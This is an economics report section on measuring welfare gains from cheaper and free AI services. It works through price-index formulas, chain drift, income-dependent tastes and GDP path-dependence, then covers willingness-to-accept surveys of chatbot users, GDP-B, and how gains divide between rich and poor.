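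Software has a 1.2% weight in core PCE, and the earlier estimate of a 1.1% fall in the index assumed that people would use no more software than before. With CES tastes, the saving is 1.8% if σ is 0.5 and 16% if σ is 2. The 16% figure is far-fetched for an index that includes rent, but a small initial weight does not guarantee a small gain.

The elasticity σ also determines the value of new products. Jaravel describes Robert Feenstra's correction for them, which assumes CES tastes. If new products take up a share n of spending and no old ones have disappeared, the statistician multiplies the index for the other products by (1 − n)^(1/(σ−1)). A new AI service with 5% of spending lowers the cost of living by 1.7% if σ is 4 and by 5% if σ is 2. As σ approaches 1, the correction grows without limit because each new product becomes harder to do without. A free service gets no correction because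 nobody spends anything on it.

### Updating the weights along the way

A fall to one sixteenth is four successive halvings. A statistician who has prices and spending shares after each halving can compute four smaller changes and multiply them together, as Korinek and McKelvey do each month. In the example, this chaining narrows the gap between the two indexes considerably, with Laspeyres falling 25% and Paasche 32%. The Fisher index falls 28.2%, close to the true 27.8%. Frequent collection of spending data is therefore worth the expense while a price is collapsing.

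Chaining can also cause an error that economists call chain drift when a price falls and then recovers. Suppose a supplier halves the price of the services for a month and then restores it. The services take 20% of spending before the promotion and 15% during it, so the chained Laspeyres index falls by 10% and then rises by 15%. It ends 3.5% above where it began, although every price is back at its old level. After twelve such promotions, the index would show 51% inflation.

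The chained Fisher index returns to its starting point in this case because the household buys its old basket again when the old prices return. If the household has become richer in the meantime, it may buy a different basket at the same prices, and then even the Fisher index can drift.

### The same prices at two incomes

CES tastes are homothetic, so rich and poor households divide their spending in the same proportions. Suppose instead that each household needs exactly 500 units of housing and spends the rest of its budget on cognitive services. Housing rises from $1 to $1.20 a unit, and services fall from $1 to $0.50.

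| Standard of living | Housing | Services | Cost at old prices | Cost at new prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 500 | 100 | $600 | $650 |
| Comfortable | 500 | 800 | $1,300 | $1,000 |

The modest life now costs 8% more and the comfortable one 23% less.

Now suppose that a household's income rises from $600 to $1,000 over the same period, which takes it from the modest life to the comfortable one. At the old prices, the two lives cost $600 and $1,300, so its real income has grown by 117%. At the new prices, they cost $650 and $1,000, so it has grown by 54%. Both figures are correct, and the first is higher because services were expensive at the old prices, so having a lot of them was worth more money then.

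Deflating the household's income by the Paasche index gives real income growth of 117%, while the Laspeyres index gives 54%. The Fisher index gives 83%, which is not the household's growth at either set of prices. When tastes are homothetic, the gap between the formulas comes from substitution, and averaging them makes sense. These households never substitute one good for the other, so the gap comes entirely from the rise in income.

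### Measuring growth at one set of prices

The example is easy because the tastes are known. Jaravel and Lashkari (2023), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, show how to do the same calculation with survey data, without specifying what tastes look like. They choose a base year and define a household's real consumption as the amount it would have to spend, at that year's prices, to live as well as it does now. Their basic procedure starts in the base year and works through the data one year at a time:

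1. In the base year, set each household's real consumption equal to its spending.
2. Calculate each household's own inflation rate up to the next year, using its own spending shares.
3. Fit a curve through these rates to show how inflation varies with real consumption.
4. Add up the slopes of all the curves since the base year. Call the total Λ.
5. Divide each household's ordinary real growth (its spending growth minus its own inflation) by 1 + Λ to get its new level of real consumption.
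6. Repeat from step 2 for the following year.

(The growth rates are logarithmic, and the same steps work backwards from a later base year.)

Suppose that since the base year, prices have risen by about 1% less for households with 10% more real consumption. Λ is then −0.1. If a household's spending grows by 5% and its own inflation is 2%, ordinary real growth is 3% and corrected growth is 3 ÷ 0.9, or 3.3%. Corrected growth is higher because the household is moving towards goods that have already become relatively cheap.

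A later base year reverses the direction of the correction. Jaravel and Lashkari applied the method to the United States from 1955 to 2019. Over that period, prices rose by about 700% for the richest households and 875% for the poorest. At 2019 prices, average real consumption grew by 1.89% a year with the correction and 2.07% without it. People in 1955 were poorer and bought more necessities, which were relatively cheap at the time, so the uncorrected method understates their real consumption by 11.5%.

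That correction is modest for 64 years, though larger than the 0.11-point annual gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes. The correction grows when prices change a lot, when the changes differ between luxuries and necessities, and when the base year is far away. AI could create the first two conditions within a few years. But the method assumes that all households have the same underlying tastes, apart from differences the survey records, and pay the same prices. The supermarket studies showed that the second assumption can fail badly.

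### Using today's budget to judge yesterday's prices

An ordinary chained index weights each price change by what people were buying at the time. Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, argue that the weights should instead reflect what people with today's tastes and standard of living would have bought at the prices of the time. Americans now spend more on health care, partly because they are older and richer. A statistician comparing the 1950s with today should therefore weight the rise in health-care prices during the 1950s by the demand of today's older, richer population.

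Baqaee and Burstein prove that this requires only the final spending shares and the elasticities of substitution, not a full account of how tastes change with age and income. In the CES example, the final share of 5.9% and a σ of 0.5 are enough to recover the 28% fall in the cost of living. If the household had also become richer and therefore ended up spending 10% on cognitive services, the same price change would have lowered its cost of living by 41%.

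The correction can be large over long periods. US productivity, measured as output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by 60% between 1947 and 2014. It would have grown by 78% if industries had kept their 1947 shares of the economy, but industries with slow productivity growth expanded, as in Baumol's mechanism. Baqaee and Burstein estimate that the growth that matters for welfare was 47% if those industries expanded only because people became richer or changed their tastes.

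This correction lowers growth measured from the starting point, whereas Jaravel and Lashkari's raises it. They studied detailed products and found that those richer people favour had become relatively cheaper. Baqaee and Burstein used broad industries, among which spending shifted towards those with slow productivity growth. The level of detail can therefore change the correction's direction as well as its size.

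A third method needs no elasticities. *Measuring Welfare by Matching Households Across Time* (Baqaee, Burstein and Koike-Mori, 2023) matches a given household today with households in earlier years that were exactly as well off, and uses their spending shares as weights. Finding the matches requires a measure of welfare, which itself depends on the matches, so the paper solves for both together. In Britain between 1974 and 2017, using official inflation overstated the real consumption of the poorest households by about 0.5% a year and understated that of the richest by about a third of a percentage point.

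Baqaee and colleagues could not calculate a result for the top 2% of households, because nobody in the earlier data had lived as well. Jaravel and Lashkari's method does give figures for such households, but Baqaee and colleagues show with artificial data that these can be badly wrong. If AI makes most people better off than anyone in the past, the problem will affect most households. Baqaee and colleagues also object that the simpler group indexes have no sound theoretical basis when living standards within a group change. Still, in the British data, an index for each tenth of households came closer to their results than the national index did, which gives some support for using group indexes for now.

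### Food and string quartets

Real GDP has the same weakness as a chained price index. If we ignore investment, government and trade, its growth rate is the average growth in consumption of each good, weighted by that good's share of spending. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (August 2026), Trammell uses a simple economy to show how far this average can diverge from well-being.

At first the economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and once concerts are established, their number grows by 1% a year. People can get only so much satisfaction from either good. As food becomes abundant, each extra meal is worth less, and people spend a growing share of their money on concerts. When half of spending goes to concerts, real GDP grows by 3% a year. When nine tenths does, it grows by 1.4%, and the rate eventually approaches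 1%.

People are better off with the concerts, since they still have as much food. But if musicians had never formed quartets, GDP growth would have stayed at 5% for ever. After 50 years, output is more than 11 times as large at 5% growth, compared with 1.6 times at 1%.

Real GDP is also path-dependent, meaning that it depends on the route an economy takes as well as where it ends up. Suppose the concerts later disappear. Real GDP falls further and ends up lower than in an economy that never had concerts, even though people have the same food in both. This happens because food growth counted for little in the years when people spent most of their money on music. Baqaee and Burstein find the same problem in chained real consumption, which can differ between two dates even if all prices and quantities are identical.

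Better data would not solve this. Surveys such as GDP-B can value new and free goods by measuring how much people would accept to give up a service. But Trammell points out that even if every good were included and correctly valued, the total would still be path-dependent unless everyone had the same homothetic tastes.

An earlier post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), applies the idea to AI. In its example, growth is 2% a year before automation. Productivity then grows by 30% a year for 14 years, and people spend nearly all the extra income on a new good. After that, output of the old good doubles every year while productivity in the new one stays constant. The old good is only one sixty-seventh of spending, so its doubling adds just 1.5% a year to GDP, less than the 2% before automation.

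In a comment on the post, Jess Riedel objected that this result requires neither new products nor automation. In Riedel's version, both goods are available from the start, and growth still slows once people have enough of the first. On this view, the example is another case of Baumol's mechanism, and past growth remains a reasonable guide to the future. Trammell anticipated this objection, replying that Baumol's argument concerns existing goods, whereas inventors could keep adding slow-growing ones even after machines have made everything else abundant. Riedel is right about the arithmetic. Whether new goods will usually grow more slowly than old ones is an empirical question, with examples on both sides. Semiconductors, for example, are newer than concerts, and their output has grown much faster.

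In his 2026 essay, Trammell gives even odds that GDP growth will at some point exceed ten times its current rate. He argues that growth below that rate would not show that AI had brought few benefits.

### Inequality and measured growth

Inequality can also lower measured growth without slowing the improvement in people's lives. *Inequality and Measured Growth* (Oberfield, 2023) models an economy in which households move to more advanced goods as they get richer. Producers learn by doing, so costs fall fastest for the goods that sell most.

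In an economy where incomes are fairly equal, rich and poor households buy many of the same goods. Producers' experience is concentrated on those goods, so their costs fall quickly, and they have a large weight in the growth figures. In a more unequal economy, the two groups' purchases overlap less and measured growth is lower. Yet in the long run, welfare improves at the same rate in both economies. Households eventually move on from any particular good, so reducing its cost raises living standards but doesn't permanently make them grow faster.

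The same model produces higher inflation for the poor than for the rich, year after year, even though both groups' welfare improves at the same rate. Most spending comes from richer households, so the goods they buy get cheaper faster. Poorer households start buying those goods later, at prices that have already fallen. Their measured inflation rate leaves out this gain, as it did for the poor family hiring its first tutor.

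So the inflation gap Jaravel found between rich and poor Americans does not prove that their living standards are moving apart. But Oberfield's result also assumes that everyone's income grows at the same rate. A household whose pay stagnates may never start buying the goods that have become cheap. Statisticians should check whether poorer households are buying these goods before dismissing an inflation gap.

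### Does GDP track living standards anyway?

Despite these problems, real GDP per person has tracked living standards well. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a good proxy for them because people value most of what it counts. Trammell agrees that people are nearly always better off in countries with higher GDP, and in the years and centuries when a given country's GDP is higher.

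Trammell answers that these correlations would exist even if faster growth were always a bad sign. Suppose the long-run growth rate were 5% divided by the number of goods people have invented. An economy with one good would grow by 5% a year and an economy with five would grow by 1%, although people would be better off with five. Richer countries would still have more of everything, recessions would still hurt, and GDP and well-being would both rise over the centuries. A researcher would find all the familiar correlations and could wrongly conclude that inventing fewer things would be better.

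Real income is still useful for some comparisons. Two households in the same town and month can choose from the same goods at similar prices, so the one that can afford more is usually better off. Real income also works fairly well for comparing one year with the next if no important price has changed very much. It is much less reliable for judging whether AI has made people better off than they would have been without it, because that means comparing two histories with different technologies.

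In *When GDP Misleads* (2026), Trammell and Jones try to avoid price indexes by inferring living standards from the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. They estimate that the average American's lifetime well-being may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional methods show roughly a doubling. But the method is too fragile to replace ordinary price and income data, because an interest rate 4 percentage points higher than the one they use would turn that gain into a fall of more than half.

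### What to publish

A statistician should publish the Laspeyres and Paasche results next to any preferred figure. If tastes are homothetic, the true change in the cost of living lies between the two indexes. In the example they are 28 points apart, so the published number depends heavily on assumptions. If more frequent spending data are available, chaining will narrow the range, but the statistician should leave out short promotions or check that they cause no drift.

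The reference prices should stay the same throughout a study. Prices from before the fall suit this report's accounts, which measure every gain in dollars at the old prices. If incomes have changed a lot, readers also need the result at the new prices, since the two results can be as far apart as 117% and 54%.

Measuring gains at old reference prices means finding how much money would have made a household as well off at those prices as it is today. Multiplying today's quantities by the old prices overstates that amount. Riedel notes that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949. At that price, the transistors in one modern phone would be worth trillions of dollars, although nobody would have paid anything close to that for one. In the CES example, a household that still spends $1,000 buys a basket that would have cost $1,882 at the old prices. But $1,384 would have made it just as well off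 at those prices, because it would have bought fewer services and more of other things than it does now.

Finally, the report should state the elasticity, the goods it applies to and how the result changes with other values. In a simulation, Jaravel and Lashkari set the elasticity of substitution between farm products, manufactured goods and services at 0.26, a figure from earlier research by Comin and colleagues. In the example, using 0.26 would reduce the true saving from 28% to 23%, and a σ of 2 would raise it to 75%.

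Spending data offer a rough check on the choice of σ. If σ is 0.5, the share of spending on cognitive services should drop from 20% to about 6%. If the share rises instead, either σ is above 1 or something besides the price has changed, such as household incomes or what the services can do. Comparing households whose incomes stayed the same would help rule out a change in income.

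## Putting a value on services people do not pay for

The formulas in the previous section give free services no value, so the designer's $30 monthly gain from them in the first table has to be estimated another way. Economists usually estimate such gains by offering people money to go without a service for a while.

### How a choice experiment works

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied this method to chatbots. In March 2026 they surveyed 2,000 American adults who had used generative AI, and 1,908 gave usable answers. They asked whether respondents would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for a month in exchange for money. Each person could only accept or refuse a single offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

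Most people find it easier to accept or refuse an offer than to name a price, and those who have to name one tend to pick a round number. Because the offers are random, the seven groups should have similar tastes, so any large difference between their answers comes from the money. The analysis has four steps:

1. Find the share of people who accept each offer.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the seven shares. The usual choice is a logit curve, which always stays between 0% and 100%.
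3. Read off the median WTA, which is the offer that half of users would accept.
4. Calculate the mean WTA from the area under the matching curve of refusals, up to the highest offer.

The curve and its median have simple formulas:

share accepting an offer of p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β × ln p))

median = e^(−α ÷ β)

The statistician chooses α and β to fit the answers. A higher α means that people are more willing to give up the service at any price, and a higher β means that acceptance rises faster as the offers grow. The study's median of $11.48 and mean of $124.50 imply a β of about 0.41, which is enough to reconstruct the curve:

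| Offer | $1 | $10 | $20 | $50 | $100 | $200 | $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who would refuse | 73% | 51% | 44% | 35% | 29% | 24% | 17% |

The mean valuation can also be calculated from the table. If 29% of users would refuse $100, the hundredth dollar adds 29 cents to the mean. Adding up these amounts for every dollar from zero to $500 gives $124.50.

Some respondents pay for their AI tools, but the method needs no correction for that. If a plan costs $20 a month and is worth $50 to its user, she would give it up for $30, because she would also save the fee. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that willingness to accept (WTA) therefore already equals consumer surplus.

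### $172 billion or $16 billion?

To get a national total, Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiply the mean by the number of users and by twelve months:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion

The same calculation with the median gives a very different result:

$11.48 × 115.33 million × 12 = $15.9 billion

They had run the same survey in July 2025 with about 1,500 people, so both figures have an earlier counterpart:

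| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 | 205.8 million | 206.3 million |
| Share using generative AI | 48% | 56% |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Yearly total using the mean | $116 billion | $172 billion |
| Yearly total using the median | $4 billion | $16 billion |

The paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in its results table but as $2.27 elsewhere, so the median rose either fivefold or 3.4-fold. Either way, it grew much faster than the mean, which rose 27%. A smaller survey in late 2024 found a median of $0.52.

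The mean is the right measure for estimating how much money it would take to compensate all users for losing AI, while the median better reflects what a typical user gains. Multiplying the median by the number of users gives what the total would be if everyone valued AI as much as the median user. By the fitted curve, 73% of users value AI at less than the mean of $124.50 a month, so adding that amount to an ordinary household's account would usually be a large overestimate.

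The $172 billion also depends heavily on the $500 limit. Of the people offered $500, 12% refused, and the calculation treats them as if they would have accepted exactly that amount. They contribute $60 of the $124.50, or $87 if we use the fitted curve's 17% instead of the actual 12%. Between half and 70% of the total therefore comes from a minority whose true valuations are unknown.

Extending the fitted curve shows what a different limit would have done:

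| Highest valuation counted | Mean WTA per month | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $201 | $279 billion |
| No limit | Infinite | Infinite |

The last row follows from the low value of β. When β is 1 or less, refusals decline so slowly as the offers rise that the area under the curve is infinite. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative, which it is if the people who refused $500 meant it. But the total then depends partly on the highest offer they chose. A statistician should keep the same cap in every survey and publish the acceptance rate at each offer, so that others can recalculate the total.

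Other choices matter less. Leaving out users aged 65 and over makes the total too low, while recruiting through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, could make it too high. Frequent users value AI most, so a sample with too many of them would raise the mean. A quarter of the respondents had a paid plan, some through work, whereas OpenAI's figures for 2025 implied about one standard subscriber for every 26 weekly users worldwide.

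Multiplying by twelve to get a yearly value is also uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people might want more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month. But in earlier experiments, people valued a year of Facebook at only about ten times as much as a month. At that ratio, the total for AI would be $144 billion.

### Did AI become more valuable in 2026?

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab repeated the survey in July 2026 and put the total at $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier. The lab splits each increase into three parts: the change in the average valuation times the old number of users, the change in the number of users times the old average valuation, and the remainder that arises because both changed. From July 2025 to March 2026, these were about $31 billion, $19 billion and $5 billion, so higher valuations contributed most.

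This reversed between March and July 2026. The total rose by another $11 billion, but the average valuation fell slightly, so the number of users must have grown by more than 6%.

The average value users place on AI can fall because new users value it less, even if existing users value it as much as before. Suppose 100 users value a service at $120 each, and ten newcomers join who value it at $40 each. The average drops to about $113. To find out whether existing users' valuations have also changed, a statistician would have to ask the same people again.

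The fall could also be due to chance. Only about 270 people saw each offer in the March survey, so the share refusing $500 could easily be 4 percentage points too high or too low, and the mean is very sensitive to that share.

### From surplus to a growth rate

A yearly total doesn't show how much faster living standards have grown because of a new service. To estimate this, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) combine the results of choice experiments with GDP in *GDP-B*, where the B stands for benefits.

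Conventional GDP can even fall when people become better off. Suppose a person buys a $200 camera and a $300 phone. When they wear out, she replaces both with a $300 smartphone that takes equally good pictures. Her spending falls from $500 to $300, which lowers GDP unless statisticians adjust for the smartphone's better quality. But she has the same services as before and $200 left over.

The GDP-B researchers tested their method on Facebook by offering 2,885 American users between $1 and $1,000 to stay off it for a month. They told the users that one in every 200 would have their choice carried out, and checked the selected users' online status for 30 days before paying them. The median willingness to accept (WTA) was $42.17 a month, or $506 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of $33 to $54 a month.

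One of their two methods takes each year's GDP and adds the money users would need as compensation for giving up Facebook. Facebook did not exist in 2003, so GDP for that year stays at $11.51 trillion. In 2017 it had 202 million American users, whose compensation adds $102 billion to a GDP of $19.39 trillion. After inflation, GDP with this addition grew by 29.50% over the 14 years, compared with 28.82% without it. The difference is 0.68 percentage points, or 0.05 points a year.

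The other method uses a reservation price, which is a price just high enough that a person would buy none of a good. In 1940 the economist John Hicks proposed using reservation prices for new goods in the period before they existed. A new good then enters the calculation like an old one whose price has fallen, and the surplus is the area of a triangle under the demand curve:

gain per user = ½ × (reservation price − current value)

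To estimate the reservation price of the 2017 version of Facebook, the researchers drew a straight line through the shares of people who kept it at each offer and extended the line until the share reached zero. That happened at about $2,790 a year in 2017 dollars. The gain per user is therefore half of $2,790 − $506, or about $1,140, and the total is $231 billion. This adds 1.54 percentage points to growth over the 14 years, or 0.11 points a year. (Those are simple averages. With compounding, growth rises from 1.83% a year to 1.91%.)

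The 0.05 figure is more reliable because it needs no reservation price. The straight line leaves out the lowest and highest offers, and including them would raise the annual growth rate from 1.91% to 2.20%. Using twice the median WTA as the reservation price, a rule of thumb from earlier research on breakfast cereal, would lower the rate to 1.84%. The line also fits the most attached users badly. It implies that nobody would keep Facebook if offered more than about $233 a month to give it up, yet over a fifth of the sample valued it at more than $1,000.

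The Facebook calculation uses the median so that extreme answers don't distort it. The AI figure comparable to Facebook's $102 billion in 2017 is therefore $16 billion for March 2026, not $172 billion.

### The value of a phone camera

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used GDP-B to value an improvement to an existing product, the smartphone camera. They asked 213 students at a Dutch university for the smallest sum they would accept to go without their phone's camera for a month. A computer then drew a random price. If it was higher than a student's figure, the student could receive that amount for giving up the camera. Students couldn't raise the payment by exaggerating, and they might miss a deal worth taking if they did. One student in fifty could be chosen to make the trade, and the researchers covered the lenses with signed tape that broke if peeled off.

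After smoothing out the many round numbers, the median was €68 a month, or over €800 a year, with a wide confidence interval of €34 to €137 a month. Adding front and back cameras to a modular phone cost about €70.

According to the paper's abstract, better smartphones add about 0.63 percentage points a year to growth, but the paper's detailed calculation gives 0.21. Even that is too high, because the calculation multiplies a monthly value by four instead of three to get a quarterly one. Correcting this error lowers the contribution to about 0.16 points, which is still based on the answers of only 213 students.

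### Can we trust the answers?

Unlike the Facebook experiment, the AI survey did not pay anyone to give anything up. Respondents who refused $500 therefore gave up no real money, and their refusals account for at least half of the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that hypothetical answers may be biased, but argue that the bias is probably similar in every survey, so changes over time are more informative than levels. This argument is reasonable for surveys a few months apart but less convincing over several years, as people learn how much they depend on AI.

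Real payments would be better, but they are harder to use for AI than for Facebook. The researchers could see when somebody logged in to Facebook. Someone paid to give up AI could still use a chatbot on another device, through an employer's software or within a search engine, and might not notice that it was AI.

Economists also disagree about whether to use willingness to accept (WTA), as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do, or willingness to pay. Income does not limit WTA, which is one reason a few very high answers can dominate the mean. A survey that asked half its respondents what they would pay to keep AI for a month would show how much of the $172 billion depends on this choice.

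The wording matters too, because a service is worth less when good substitutes remain. Suppose the designer uses two chatbots and would give up either one for $2, since the other is nearly as good. She might want $30 to give up both. Adding the separate values gives $4, far less than the two are worth together. The AI survey avoids this problem if respondents understood the question to cover all AI tools at once. The paper's main text quotes the question as "all AI tools", but the questionnaire has "any AI tool". Someone who took this to mean one chatbot would have accepted a much smaller sum.

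A more basic difficulty is that habit may make losing AI worse than never having had it. The first section assumed the two were equally bad when it used WTA to measure the full benefit of a free service. An accountant who has used AI for two years may have given up her reference books and lost touch with the colleague she used to ask. Her first month without AI would be worse than any month before she started using it. WTA correctly measures what she would lose today, but it overstates how much better off she is than before she had AI.

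### When people wish nobody had the service

People may also use a service only because others do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked what students would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then repeated the question, adding that they would also ask other participants at the university to leave. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants there to leave together. The averages for current users were:

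| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Needs to be paid $55 | Needs to be paid $47 |
| Leave when others are also asked to | Needs to be paid $39 | Needs to be paid $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

A standard choice experiment includes only the first question. It would record a surplus of $55 from TikTok for people who would, on average, pay to have it switched off across their campus. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which many people use the product mainly because they fear missing out. In their experiment, only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without Maps, which has no social component.

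The experiment doesn't show how many people feel trapped. Judging by their offers, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Older adults may also feel less pressure to join in than students.

Some uses of chatbots are competitive, such as writing the cover letters described earlier. Suppose 100 people apply for the same job, and each would have to be paid $40 to write their letter without AI while the others keep using it. A choice experiment would record a surplus of $4,000. But if nobody had AI, each applicant would lose only the time it saves them.

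How far this reduces the $172 billion depends on what people use AI for. Almost half of the respondents use it for work, where they may be competing with one another. But 84% use it to look things up, which is more like using Maps, since a recipe is just as useful when the neighbours can find it too. Researchers could estimate the reduction by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month if everyone in their line of work lost it too.

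### Measuring time instead

Economists can also value free services by the time people spend on them, as Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow did for the internet in a 2006 paper. Internet access took up about 0.2% of American consumer spending in 2004, but around 10% of people's leisure time. People with higher wages give up more potential earnings for each hour they spend online. By comparing how much leisure time people with different wages spent online, Goolsbee and Klenow estimated how easily people could do without the internet. They put the consumer surplus at around 2% of full income, which includes the value of people's time. Brynjolfsson and Oh used a related method in *The Attention Economy* (2012) and found that free internet services created over $100 billion a year in consumer surplus in the United States.

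The simplest version multiplies hours by wages, which can greatly overstate what users gain. Facebook users spent about 240 hours a year on the site in 2017. At $20 an hour, that is $4,800 each and almost $970 billion in total, nearly ten times the $102 billion from the choice experiment. The larger figure measures what the time was worth, not how much more users gained by spending it on Facebook than on other things they enjoy, such as watching television or meeting friends.

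Time spent using AI is an especially poor guide to its value, because people often use AI to save time. If a better chatbot answers the designer's tax question in two minutes instead of twenty, a method based on minutes of use records a 90% fall in value. The method works better for AI that people use for entertainment or company. For tax questions, a statistician should measure the minutes saved, which requires knowing how long the task would have taken without AI.

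### Counting what it costs to provide

National accountants prefer methods that start from market transactions. *Measuring the "Free" Digital Economy Within the GDP and Productivity Accounts* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2017) treats free content as barter. Users look at advertisements in exchange for articles or videos, and the media company sells their attention to advertisers. The paper values the content at its production cost. Including it raises estimated US growth between 2005 and 2015 from 1.42% to 1.53% a year. The increase would have been larger if free digital content had not partly replaced free print content, such as newspapers.

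These 0.11 points cover all free content paid for by advertising and marketing. The *GDP-B* estimate for Facebook alone is between 0.05 and 0.11 points a year. The methods give such different results because production cost leaves out consumer surplus, which a choice experiment tries to measure. The cost method fits easily into the national accounts and doesn't depend on survey answers. *A Note on the Value of Free Services* (2019) treats advertising or data revenue as a first benchmark, but accepts that a service may be worth considerably more to its users.

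For AI, the cost method would count the cost of the computing needed to serve people who pay nothing. The price of AI answers fell by 94% in a year, so the cost of producing them presumably fell too. Unless people asked for many more answers, the measured value of free AI would fall sharply even though users received the same help as before. The method is therefore useful for measuring what suppliers spend on free users, but it does not measure how much those users gain.

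The Productivity Institute's *Measuring the value of free digital goods* instead values free services by the price of their premium equivalents. With a $20 monthly plan, this method would put the value of AI to 115 million Americans at about $28 billion a year, which is more than the total based on the median and much less than the one based on the mean. By the fitted curve, more than half of users would accept less than $20 to go without AI altogether, so the price overstates AI's value to them, while understating it for people who would refuse $500.

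### Taking the service away

The most direct method is to take the service away from some people and see what happens. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The group spent more time with family and friends and watched more television alone than those who kept Facebook. They also knew less about the news, held less polarized political views and reported slightly higher well-being.

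After the experiment, participants used Facebook less than before and wanted less money to give it up again. We would expect this if habit had inflated their first answers, and Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus. But the well-being results are hard to turn into dollars, because participants had asked for money to do something that apparently made them happier. They may have misjudged what a month without Facebook would be like, or they may have cared about things a happiness survey doesn't measure, such as following the news.

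Researchers could run a similar experiment with AI by asking people for their WTA, paying a random group to stop using AI for a month, and then asking everyone again. They should also record how long tasks took, how well people did them and what they bought instead. If the people who gave up AI asked for much less money the second time, statisticians should use the lower figure for the gain from having AI. If they asked for more because they had just learned how much they relied on it, even the $500 cap might be too low for many of them.

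## Dividing the value of free services between rich and poor

A free service costs everyone the same, so its benefits might be spread more evenly than those of services people pay for. A national total, such as the $172 billion for AI, can't show how evenly the benefits are spread. To divide the total between rich and poor, a statistician needs to know who uses the service, which version they get and how much each group gains.

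### Ten free services in 13 countries

*The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) is the main earlier attempt to measure how this value is divided, and covers search engines, maps and social media. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries, including the United States, Mexico, Romania and Japan, whether they would stop using Facebook for a month in exchange for a random sum between $5 and $100. Each answer had a 2% chance of being carried out. Of those offered $5, 81% refused, as did 24% of those offered $100. The median willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which a user would give up Facebook, was $31 a month. Country medians ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

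The researchers could check whether someone had left Facebook but not whether someone had stopped using Google Maps, so they valued the other nine services by ranking. Respondents saw three items at a time and picked the most and least valuable. The items included the ten services, meeting friends in person and sums of money. A regression turned these choices into each service's value relative to Facebook, so a service twice as valuable as Facebook was worth twice as many dollars. Google Search came first, ahead of meeting friends.

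The ten services together were worth $2.52 trillion a year, or 5.95% of the 13 countries' combined GDP. This figure is rough because it multiplies hypothetical rankings by the value of Facebook, which the paper gives as $246 billion in one place and $284 billion in another. The researchers also dropped a third of the respondents whose questions included two sums of money, because they failed a check on whether they had compared the sums sensibly.

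Users in poorer countries gained more relative to their income. For each additional $10,000 of GDP per person, the ten services' value as a share of GDP per person was 2.09 percentage points lower. That estimate gives more weight to countries with more Facebook users. When all 13 countries count equally, the difference is 1.11 points and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

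The evidence within countries is more indirect, because the researchers did not know anyone's income. Instead, they divided the users in each country into three groups by the estimated wealth of the area where they lived, using a grid of 2.4 km squares. The median value users placed on Facebook was similar in all three groups. The same amount is a larger share of a small income, so the researchers conclude that free digital services reduce inequality in welfare.

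Imprecise data can also make rich and poor users' answers look similar. Facebook's guess at an American user's zip code is right at most 68% of the time, and some rich people live in poor areas, so the groups look more alike than they are. Users with and without a college degree gave similar answers in the survey too, which makes the result more credible. But the data could still hide a moderate difference between rich and poor.

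A more serious gap is that everyone in the sample used Facebook. On average, Facebook's active users make up 59% of the population in these countries. People who are not online get nothing from any of the ten services, and many of them are probably poor. Five of the eight authors also worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research, and three of the ten services belong to Meta. The authors disclosed this, but Meta has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

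### The same answer from a rich and a poor user

The amount people will accept to give up a service depends partly on how much they need the money. A small budget does not cap willingness to accept (WTA), but someone behind on the rent may take a small sum to give up something that matters a great deal to them.

Suppose a care worker earns $20,000 a year and uses a free chatbot to understand letters from her landlord and the benefits office, because she has no one else to advise her. An engineer who earns $80,000 uses the same chatbot to plan holidays and edit emails. The care worker would give it up for $20 a month, because that would cover her bus fares for a week. The engineer would want $100 a month, because smaller sums make no difference to him.

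| Yearly gain | Care worker | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| In dollars | $240 | $1,200 |
| As a share of income | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Weighted, if a dollar matters 8 times as much to the care worker | $1,920 | $1,200 |

The engineer gains five times as much in dollars and slightly more as a share of income, but the care worker gains more in weighted welfare. Comparing gains as shares of income also weights them, counting a dollar to the care worker four times as much as a dollar to the engineer because her income is a quarter of his. Any weight above five puts her ahead. Choosing the weight is a value judgement and can't be done from the survey answers.

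A national total in plain dollars counts the engineer's answer five times as much as hers, just as the official price index gives more weight to people who spend more.

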